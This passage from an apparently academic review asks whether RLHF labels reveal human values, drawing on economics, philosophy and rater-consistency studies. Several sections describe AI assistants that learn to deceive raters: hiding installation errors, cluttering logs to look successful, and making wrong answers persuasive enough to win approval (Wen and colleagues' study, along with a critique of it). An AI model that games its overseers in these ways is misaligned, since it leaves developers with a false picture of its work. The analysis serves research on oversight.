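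Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is not really the best, the policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. The proof starts from the identity

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

RLHF picks the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy's true value is lower than the best policy's, raters must overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy's.

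### When modelling the rater's view helps

So far the developer has ignored the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues then suppose that the developer knows exactly what the rater sees and what the rater believes as a result. Sometimes this knowledge solves the problem completely.

In their second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install an add-on called NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had not tried. A verbose option reports success but clutters the log. Suppose stopping after Python is worth 0, a quiet success 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1, and that the installation works 90% of the time. The quiet installation is best, with an average value of 4.4. But if the rater is 80% confident that a short log means a quiet success, stopping looks worth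 4, and ordinary RLHF teaches the assistant to stop after Python. If the rater is only 50% confident, stopping looks worth 2.5 and the verbose installation 3.5, so the assistant learns to clutter the log.

A developer who knows about the 80% can correct the error. The value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its states, so the developer can work out the value of stopping after Python from three logs that the rater can recognise. It equals the value of failing after Python, minus the value of failing without Python, plus the value of doing nothing. The result is 0. The labels give the short log a value of 4, so 80% of the value of a quiet success must be 4, and a quiet success is worth 5.

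But the developer can't get the 80% from the labels. A rater who is 50% confident and values a quiet success at 8 would also put the short log at 4. The developer needs to know either the rater's beliefs or the values to infer the other. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with beliefs in place of the planner, and Lang and colleagues cite that result. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors about the beliefs are tolerable in cases like this one. A developer who assumes 75% instead of 80% gets a value of 5.33 instead of 5. They leave open how to find out a rater's beliefs in the first place.

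In the CUDA example, even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs is not enough to infer the rater's values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to discard errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater considers them equally likely, the developer can add 10 to the value of success with errors discarded and subtract 10 from the value of ordinary success. The new values predict every label just as well, but a system trained on them would discard errors on purpose.

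Lang and colleagues prove the general rule that two reward functions are indistinguishable when the difference between them has the same average for everything the rater might see. Only trivial differences meet this condition in the Python example, but some harmful ones do in the CUDA example, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad.

### Beliefs about features

People who read a log don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a more realistic model, in which the rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. The rater forms an impression of how strongly each feature is present and adds up the features' values. To keep the mathematics simple, Lang and Forré mostly have the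 rater give a numerical score instead of choosing between two options.

In one of their examples, a rater scores several pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that the rater doesn't notice. The rater believes all the code is secure, so the scores contain no information about how much the rater minds security flaws. A reward function that favours security flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater noticed.

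The developer can resolve this by adding one piece of code with a flaw that the rater does notice. Suppose the rater gives 1 to valid code that seems safe and −4 to otherwise identical code with an obvious flaw. A flaw must then be worth −5. The developer can now correct the score of the code with the hidden flaw from 1 to −4, although the rater is still mistaken about it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that anyone who knows what mix of features the rater believed each example had can infer the true value of any output whose real mix can be built by adding and subtracting those believed mixes.

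The developer again has to know those impressions, but Lang and Forré point out that many accounts of a rater's beliefs fit the same scores. An extreme account has a single feature called "goodness", which the rater perceives in amounts that exactly match the scores. This account fits any scores, whatever the true values are.

They also show that the developer does not need the exact account. A richer one is enough if it can express everything the exact account can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such an account, because these models may already encode most of the features that people care about. They proposed this for later experiments, and it relies on evidence about raters' beliefs beyond the scores.

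### What the rater thinks the system can do

A rater who sees everything in a clip and understands the environment perfectly may still have to guess how competent the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Both drives end safely in the clips. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the inland road is better if it sometimes swerves. The regret model assumes that raters imagine the best possible driving. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that raters imagine the driving they expect from the car after training.

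They tested whether changing such expectations affects labels. One group of participants first watched a simulated car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious.

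Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we randomly pair people from these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the good driving. The control group did not differ significantly from either.

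The result is suggestive, but the analysis discarded more than two in five participants and all the less confident answers. Watching the car crash might also have affected the labels by making participants care more about safety, not just think less of the car. In written comments, participants who had seen the crashes rated the car's abilities lower, so their beliefs probably changed. But this doesn't rule out a change in their values too, and the labels would look the same either way.

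Simulations by Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters' wrong expectations can affect training. An agent had to cross a small grid with cliffs, and simulated raters labelled its routes. When the agent never moved at random, labels from raters who expected this led to an average return of 7.9, against 3.5 for raters who expected half its moves to be random. When half its moves really were random, raters who expected that did better, with −7.4 against −8.5. In one exception, when 10% of moves were random, raters who expected none did better than raters who expected 10%.

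A developer who knew what raters expected could correct the error by including those expectations in the rater model. But a rater might prefer the cautious car because they value safety highly and trust the car, or because they value safety less and don't trust it, and the preference is equally consistent with both. The same ambiguity arises when a rater prefers a chatbot to say "ask your doctor" instead of answering a medical question. If the rater's distrust comes from experience with older, weaker systems, training on the label would make a new system more cautious than the rater would want if they knew how good it was.

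Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they work. This could make the raters' expectations more accurate.

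## Whether stated preferences are less ambiguous than actions

A rater who marks one answer as better is also telling the developer that it is better. People usually learn more about what others want by asking than by watching. If Alice says after the poker game that she called because she wanted the money, most people would stop wondering whether she meant to flatter Bob. Labels might therefore be less ambiguous than behaviour because they resemble speech, whatever formula the developer uses to interpret them.

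### An action, a statement and a label

Suppose Maria takes the train to work. This action serves a goal, such as arriving on time or having an hour to read. She doesn't do it to inform anyone, and if she has chosen badly, she bears the consequences, like arriving late.

If Maria tells a colleague that she prefers the train to the bus, she states a preference. She names both alternatives, and she means to tell the colleague something about herself.

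Suppose a company pays Maria to read two travel plans from a chatbot, one by train and one by bus, and click on the better one. Her label has the form of a statement, because the click means "this plan is better". But clicking is also an action she takes to earn money, finish the batch and keep her job. She will never make either journey. The company may also have told her what to count as better, so her label may reflect its standard instead of hers.

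Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which they collect by asking people, from *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people buy or do. A label doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because Maria does make a choice, but only about where to click.

### The case for asking

Someone who sees Maria on the train platform has to guess what she turned down. Perhaps she dislikes the bus, or perhaps there was no bus that morning. Her statement that she prefers the train to the bus removes this doubt, and she can add that she likes to read on the way.

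People can also answer questions about situations where nobody has acted yet. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot should break bad news to a patient can write two versions and ask people which is kinder. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, but a real developer doesn't, and asking is often the only practical way to find out.

Speakers usually want to be understood. If the colleague concludes that Maria collects train numbers as a hobby, she can correct him, whereas commuters don't change their behaviour to help an observer interpret it. Speakers can also report their own mistakes. Someone who says "I always order dessert and then regret it" is describing their planner as well as their values.

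Some economists hoped to do without such reports. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, choice is the basic concept and a preference ordering only formally represents what people choose. The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choices reveal preferences only if we already know something about people's motives.

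Sen's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Suppose each has learned never to betray a partner, so both stay silent. An economist who assumes that people choose what they prefer would conclude that each prisoner prefers silence. But each still prefers a shorter sentence for himself, and judged by those preferences, both are better off than if they had acted on them. Sen concluded that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning preferences through introspection and conversation, and had underestimated the difficulty of inferring them from behaviour.

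This is a good argument for asking people questions, but it also applies to labels. A rater who has learned to always pick the answer that cites a source will choose as if they valued sources. Lambert and colleagues cite Sen's article for the difference between choosing something and judging it to be better, and a label could reflect either.

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. He discusses a dinner guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but takes nothing when only one is left. The guest's preference seems to reverse, but both choices make sense if the guest thinks it is rude to take the last apple. Similarly, a cycle in a rater's labels shows that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit, but not whether the rater is confused or is following a sensible rule that the developer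 doesn't know about.

In a 1977 passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen also questioned whether a single ranking could reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they actually choose. A reward model gives each answer one score, and people readily describe that score in any of these ways.

### Why the theorem still covers speech

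Speaking is an action, so it is part of a person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can include the whole history so far. When Maria says "I prefer the train", she is therefore taking an action in the state where a colleague has just asked her. Theorem 1 applies to this action as it does to boarding the train, so for every reward function, some planner makes it compatible with everything Maria says and does.

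Some of these planners are ordinary. Maria might prefer the bus but say she prefers the train to impress a colleague who cares about the climate. She might be wrong about her own preference, and would find that she was happier on the bus if she tried it for a month. Or she and her colleague might mean different things by "prefer", and she is saying which one she thinks people ought to use.

Her colleague can treat her statement as true only by assuming that she is sincere and knows her own preferences, and that they share a language. These assumptions are often reasonable, and may well be safer than those needed to interpret her behaviour, which is why asking usually works. But they serve the same function as a planner, since they link what she values to what she says.

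The assumption about meaning is easy to overlook in RLHF because everyone seems to speak the same language. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences, give the example of asking raters for the more "helpful" answer. One rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Their labels will differ even if they agree about how much information, support and practicality matter. Asking each rater the same question again won't reveal the problem, because each can apply their own meaning consistently.

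To separate values from bias, a developer could ask raters how rational they are. If a rater says that a confident tone misled them, the developer could attribute the tone's effect to bias. That report is useful evidence, but the rater produces it by the same imperfect processes as the label. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

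### Davidson on interpreting a speaker

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand an unfamiliar language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who can only watch what speakers do and what happens around them. He concluded that no translation would be uniquely correct, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. In the 1970s, his student Donald Davidson developed the idea as *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes.

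Suppose a speaker says "gavo" whenever it rains. The word may mean "it is raining", and the speaker may be right, or it may mean "it is dry", and the speaker may wrongly believe that it is dry whenever it rains. Both accounts fit everything the speaker does with the word. What people say depends on both meaning and belief, just as what they do depends on both values and planning, and in each case a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

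Davidson answered that the interpreter has to apply a *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and are mostly true. The interpreter then rejects the second account of "gavo", because it makes the speaker wrong about the weather every time it rains. Davidson argued that unless we find someone largely coherent and largely right, we have no grounds for saying that they have beliefs or speak a language at all, so he did not think of charity as a guess that further observation might confirm.

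If Davidson is correct, every listener needs an assumption that behaviour can't supply, so needing one is not a defect specific to RLHF. The principle of charity also gives a principled reason to reject the hypothesis that a rater hates good answers but always picks them, because that rater would get every choice wrong by their own standards.

The principle of charity doesn't settle the harder cases, though, because we can assume that people are right about most things without assuming they are right about a particular one. The rater who chose the wrong answer about the two medicines because it sounded confident can be right about the weather, the price of bread and most other medical questions. We can interpret that rater charitably and still not know how much of the tone's effect on their labels reflects what they value and how much is bias.

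### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Some researchers in reward learning deliberately treat statements and actions alike. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off. They call all of these *reward-rational choices*. To interpret one, the robot needs to know what options the person was choosing from, and it needs a *grounding function*, ψ, that says what each option means for the robot's behaviour. It then assumes that the person chose option c with probability

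P(c) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over all the options c′.

This is the Boltzmann formula again. If an option is consistent with several behaviours, r is their average reward.

In a comparison, the person chooses between the two behaviours on the screen, and each option stands for itself. In a demonstration, the person chooses from everything they could have done. When someone can switch a robot off, they choose between pressing the button, which stands for the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone, which stands for the robot carrying on.

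Spoken instructions are less straightforward, because the robot has to guess what else the person might have said. Suppose a robot can cross a rug, go around it or stay put. One person values these at −1, 2 and 0, and wants the robot to go around. Another values them at −1, 0 and 2, and wants it to stay put. "Don't cross the rug" allows the robot to go around or stay put, and those two options have an average value of 1 for both people.

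If they could also have said "cross the rug" or "stay where you are", and β is 1, the first person says "don't cross the rug" 67% of the time and the second only 26% of the time, because "stay where you are" is a better instruction for the second. A robot that hears "don't cross the rug" therefore has evidence that the speaker wants it to go around. But if the robot assumes that the only alternative was "cross the rug", it will expect both people to say "don't cross the rug" 88% of the time, so hearing it won't help the robot tell which of them is speaking.

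Comparisons avoid the problem of guessing which options a person had, because the developer has put both on the screen. Jeon and colleagues point out that when a robot can't see the options, it may get them wrong and infer a worse reward. In their simulations, demonstrations were the best feedback to ask for at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

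The unification assumes that one reward function lies behind everything the person does and says, that the robot knows the options and what each one means, and that people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula. Jeon and colleagues show that this formula follows if people get within some margin of the best reward on average and we assume as little as possible about them otherwise. Those minimal assumptions leave out further patterns, such as a bias towards confident answers. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

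Even the options in a comparison are less clear when the rater is at work. Maria chooses between the train plan and the bus plan, but she also chooses whether to click now or read for another two minutes. If she clicks early because the batch is long, the formula counts the effect of her haste as evidence about the travel plans. The screen shows all her options only if she cares about nothing except which answer is better.

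Under this approach, a statement is evidence of what someone values only given an assumption about how people's values affect what they say, so statements have no special status as evidence.

### When the way of asking changes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that two reasonable ways of asking people what they prefer often give different rankings. The rankings would match if people had settled preferences and reported them accurately.

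A bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 is worth $3.95 on average. A bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 is worth $3.94. Many people who choose the safer bet from a pair like this still put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, and mainly about the size of the prize when they name a price, because the prize and the price are both in dollars.

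A developer who collected only choices could fit them with scores that rank the safer bet first, while one who collected only prices would rank the riskier bet first, and neither would see a problem. Someone who collected both would know that the choices and prices can't both reflect one fixed ranking, but still wouldn't know which to trust. People might value the bets as their prices suggest but be too timid when they choose, or they might value them as their choices suggest but let the large prize distort their prices.

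Reversals also suggest that people may have no ranking to report. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete set of preferences before they are asked, and that they build an answer, a *constructed preference*, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Framing effects also suggest this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures are equivalent.

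Surveys are also subject to *hypothetical bias*, economists' term for people's tendency to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. Raters are in a similar position, since they neither buy the answer they choose nor act on it. But either the statement or the payment could misrepresent what a person values. Someone who says they would give $50 to a charity and then gives $10 may have exaggerated their generosity, or may value the charity that much but have failed to act accordingly.

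### Similar questions, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people who provide feedback on AI systems give similar scores to similar material. They used two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm and were told to rely on their own values and judgement. The scale ran from 0 (as harmless as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (as harmful as asking how to traffic children).

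Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with a small language model and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Chatbots' answers | How harmful a prompt is |
| Minimum similarity of the prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
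| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures need careful interpretation because similar prompts don't always deserve similar scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. In nearly all the others, someone gave different scores to different answers to the same prompt. This was reasonable for the answers that named Zuma and Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, for example.

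The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues give the average difference across all candidate pairs as 23.7 points. If only 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, which seems too high. In an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent. So the 19.9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

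The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. For instance, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. The other three pairs are a better test because they make the same request in different words. For these pairs, people's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

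Even these rates may not be typical, because Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement. They generated versions of each prompt at eleven levels of harm and aimed to take 64% of the final set from the middle three. People probably give steadier scores to clear cases. On a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, for example, only 5% of participants gave scores more than 30 points apart.

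The most striking example is a pair of prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. The first mentions overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. The average score also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so the difference was not due to one careless participant. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct their judgements from surface wording. It might also show that people who know little about reactors think "maximising power" sounds like good management, in which case the problem is a false belief.

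### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for an identical answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

They sorted the cases into four kinds:

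- 25 were *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no real opinion but answered anyway. The greeting is an example.
- 14 were constructed preferences. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- 4 were measurement artefacts. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's question, and someone scored this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.
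- 1 was a genuine preference that had not yet settled, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later.

The sorting depends heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of any reasonable preference about such an exchange. As one would expect, all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. Since they examined only inconsistent cases, the percentages don't show how common each kind is among scores in general.

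Some cases may also have a more innocent explanation. If people score an answer relative to others they have just seen, they could reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside two broken replies and 10 beside two charming ones.

All this evidence concerns scores, whereas RLHF mostly uses choices between two answers. Someone who is stricter on Friday than on Monday might give every answer 20 fewer points but still rank the answers in the same order. Scores can therefore change a lot without affecting the choices used as labels. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely evaluates the same output twice, so we can't use them to check how stable the labels are.

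### How much the inconsistency matters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. People with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than people above the median.

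To see whether this would affect decisions, they repeatedly drew five people at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The result changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% of them, and the two counts added together are 18.7%. The headline figure is closer to the combined percentage.

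The measure is a more serious concern, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for help to a request for methods. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be making careful distinctions, while one who scores them all 90 may be reacting to the topic. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, so they will count as less consistent unless their other scores vary even more. The result shows that verdicts from small groups depend on who is in the group, but not that the people whose scores varied less reported more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

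### Whether a better noise model would be enough

A developer might respond to these findings by adding parameters to the Bradley–Terry model, such as a separate β for each rater and an adjustment for each item.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but reply that developers should treat the four kinds of answer differently. They should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people are constructing their preferences, repair the task where it confuses people, and train on the rest. A model that treats all four as different amounts of noise cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information about values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that the inconsistency they found is not symmetric, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient.

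The point about leniency is the weaker one. A model can represent each rater's leniency as a constant, which cancels out when that rater compares two answers.

The main point is stronger, although a richer model can accommodate some of it. Xing's model of attention, for example, can represent a non-attitude as an attention multiplier of zero and an effect of wording as a default. A developer could estimate how much wording changes people's choices by repeating and rewording the questions. But where the multiplier is zero, any value the model produces comes from the developer's prior or from other comparisons, not from the rater's answer.

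Even after the model has estimated an effect, the developer has to decide whether to correct for it, as with the confident tone. Suppose mentioning alarms makes people score a prompt about reactors 15 points higher. The mention may frighten people into exaggerating the danger, or it may remind them of a danger they would otherwise overlook.

### If there was no preference before the question

Lambert and colleagues list the existence of human preferences as the first assumption behind RLHF. They note that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist, and regard them as a convenient summary of people's habits, duties and sense of what others expect.

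The doubt is plausible for trivial questions. The indifferent rater, who values nothing and clicks out of habit, seemed absurd as a description of a whole person, but may accurately describe someone scoring a chatbot's reply to "Hello". If so, the developer has no preference to infer, however well a label score fits the answers.

People who have no preference between two answers do little harm if they choose at random. But if they tend to click on the longer answer, or the one that sounds more confident, the reward model will learn that habit as it would any shared bias.

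A person with constructed preferences does care about something, but may value both accuracy and warmth without having decided how to weigh them. Suppose such people choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time when the instructions emphasise accuracy, and 30% of the time when they emphasise warmth. If the developer uses each set of instructions equally often, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If four in five comparisons emphasise warmth, A wins only 42%. Which answer gets the higher score therefore depends on the developer's choice of instructions, even though the people are the same.

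Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such frequencies can still be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, we can reasonably call this a weak preference for A and train on it. But this requires a list of contexts and a weight for each, and the person has supplied neither. We could instead aim for the preference the person would reach after thinking carefully, but people who think about a question in different ways may reach different conclusions, so someone still has to decide which way of thinking counts.

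Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was that too many reward functions fit a person's behavior. When people construct their preferences, perhaps none of those reward functions is the true one either. In that case, a more accurate rater model wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no settled value for it to represent.

### What a label keeps of a statement

The table compares an action, such as taking the train, with something Maria might say in conversation and with a label she might give at work.

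| Source of doubt | Action | Statement in conversation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the alternatives were | The observer has to guess | The speaker can name them | Both are on the screen |
| Whether poor planning hid the goal | Often a problem | Less of a problem | Less of a problem if the rater can see the results |
| Whether the person meant it | They bear the consequences | The listener has to assume sincerity | The developer has to assume honesty and effort |
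| What the person meant | Actions have no stated meaning | The listener can ask | Depends on how the rater understood "better" |
| Why they preferred it | The observer has to guess | The speaker can explain | Usually not recorded |
| Whether the question created the preference | No one asked a question | Possible | Possible |

Statements therefore remove some of the ambiguity in actions, especially about what the alternatives were and how the person planned. But they add uncertainty about whether the person is sincere, what they mean, and how the question affected their answer. In conversation, the benefit usually outweighs this added uncertainty because people can explain themselves and correct misunderstandings.

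A label records the named alternatives but omits the rater's explanation and any correction. One rater might say, "I chose C because it was the clearest", and another, "I chose C because it sounded sure, but I don't know much about medicine". A listener would draw different conclusions from the two remarks, but in RLHF both raters produce the same label.

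## Whether RLHF has to infer values at all

A developer who only wants to predict which answer raters will choose doesn't need to know why they choose it. One could therefore reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that a theorem about hidden values is irrelevant to RLHF, which uses people's judgments to train a model to produce more of the outputs they approve of.

### What the reply gets right

Predicting labels is ordinary supervised learning. The developer fits the reward model to some of the labels and checks how well it predicts the rest. If it reliably beats guessing on those, it has found a real pattern in what people choose. The four accounts of the rater in the medicine example all predict the same labels, so a developer who only wants to predict labels doesn't have to choose between them.

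The predictions may fail after training, when the language model writes answers unlike any that raters have compared. The developer can also test this by asking raters to compare the new answers. The developer can therefore measure approval at every stage, provided they specify whose approval they mean and how long people have to decide.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The *oracle reward* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct program. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the *proxy reward* is an automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a reward model. Held-out labels measure only the gap between the proxy and the human verdict. Even if the reward model predicts every label perfectly, the gap between the human verdict and what the developer really wants stays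 the same.

### Christiano's argument

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF, explained why predicting what people do might not be enough. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. He calls it "easy" because neither data nor computing power is in short supply, but he thinks it remains wide open.

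If a developer skips the problem and uses the table only to predict, a system that follows those predictions will behave exactly like the person. For example, if the person is a doctor who gets one dose in twenty wrong, the system will too. To do better than the doctor, the system needs a model of the doctor's mistakes to determine which parts of the doctor's behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

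Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it selects models for predictive accuracy. The most accurate model of the doctor reproduces the wrong doses along with the right ones, and its accuracy doesn't show which are mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing all their behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

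He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is accurate enough. Such a model can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Recognising a better answer

Comparisons weaken this argument because people can often recognise an answer that is better than any they could write. Christiano's table also records what the person would say when shown any two answers, and a developer can use those entries to judge answers rather than to write them.

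Suppose someone writes a good limerick one time in ten but always recognizes a good one. A system that imitates their writing will also succeed one time in ten. If the system instead writes 20 limericks of the same standard and keeps the one the person would like best, it will end up with a good limerick 88% of the time, without anyone having to explain what was wrong with the others.

Some ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* are consistent with this. Crowdworkers scored texts such as news summaries and product descriptions from 1 to 5. Two of the four language models, Falcon 40B and MPT 30B, averaged 3.79 and 3.76, compared with 3.62 for reference texts from the original datasets. The other two models scored slightly below the references. The differences are small, but a model that imitated the references perfectly would have scored 3.62.

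RLHF can therefore go beyond what people can write, but it relies on a model of human error. It assumes that people can make mistakes when they write, but that their choices between finished answers are correct apart from random slips. This is probably safer than trusting everything people write, but it is still a normative assumption, and it fails wherever raters misjudge what they are shown.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some hard questions are right, 88% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but very persuasive. Each rater independently approves 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 99% of the persuasive ones. If the developer keeps only answers that one rater approves, the share of right answers rises from 10% to 59%. If three raters must all approve, it rises to 79%. But with 17 raters it falls to 50%, and with 50 it falls to 4%, because each extra rater rejects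 10% of the remaining right answers but only 1% of the persuasive ones.

Stronger training has the same effect as requiring approval from more raters. If an answer's score is the logarithm of its approval rate, training with the penalty τ set to 1/50 gives exactly the same mix of answers as requiring 50 approvals. Aiming for approval improves the answers up to a point and then makes them worse, even though the approval rate keeps rising.

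Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. In one experiment, 35 people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, ten students had ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its outputs rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

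These increases are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their criticism concerns the RLHF set-up, so it may not affect the finding that people working under these time limits accepted 30–47% of the wrong outputs even before RLHF.

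### Why approval should count

A developer who aims for raters' approval still needs a reason to want it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters might play (extension, evidence and authority), and each gives a different reason. Authority is the only one under which there might be no hidden value to infer.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' standard to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Its designers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A label is then wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and they can check by labelling some of the pairs themselves.

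Whether RLHF has to infer values then depends on what the designers want. If they want the answers they would click on, they can get them without inferring values. But designers also read quickly, and a confident tone may fool them as easily as it fools the raters they hire. If they want answers that are correct or harmless, their clicks are only evidence of which answers those are, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the designers as it did to the raters.

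Under *evidence*, raters help the developer find out facts, such as whether a dose is safe or whether a community finds a joke offensive. Their errors matter here because the facts don't depend on what they click. More raters help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 raters judging independently, the majority is right 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The developer can't tell from the labels alone which situation applies, since both produce a clear majority.

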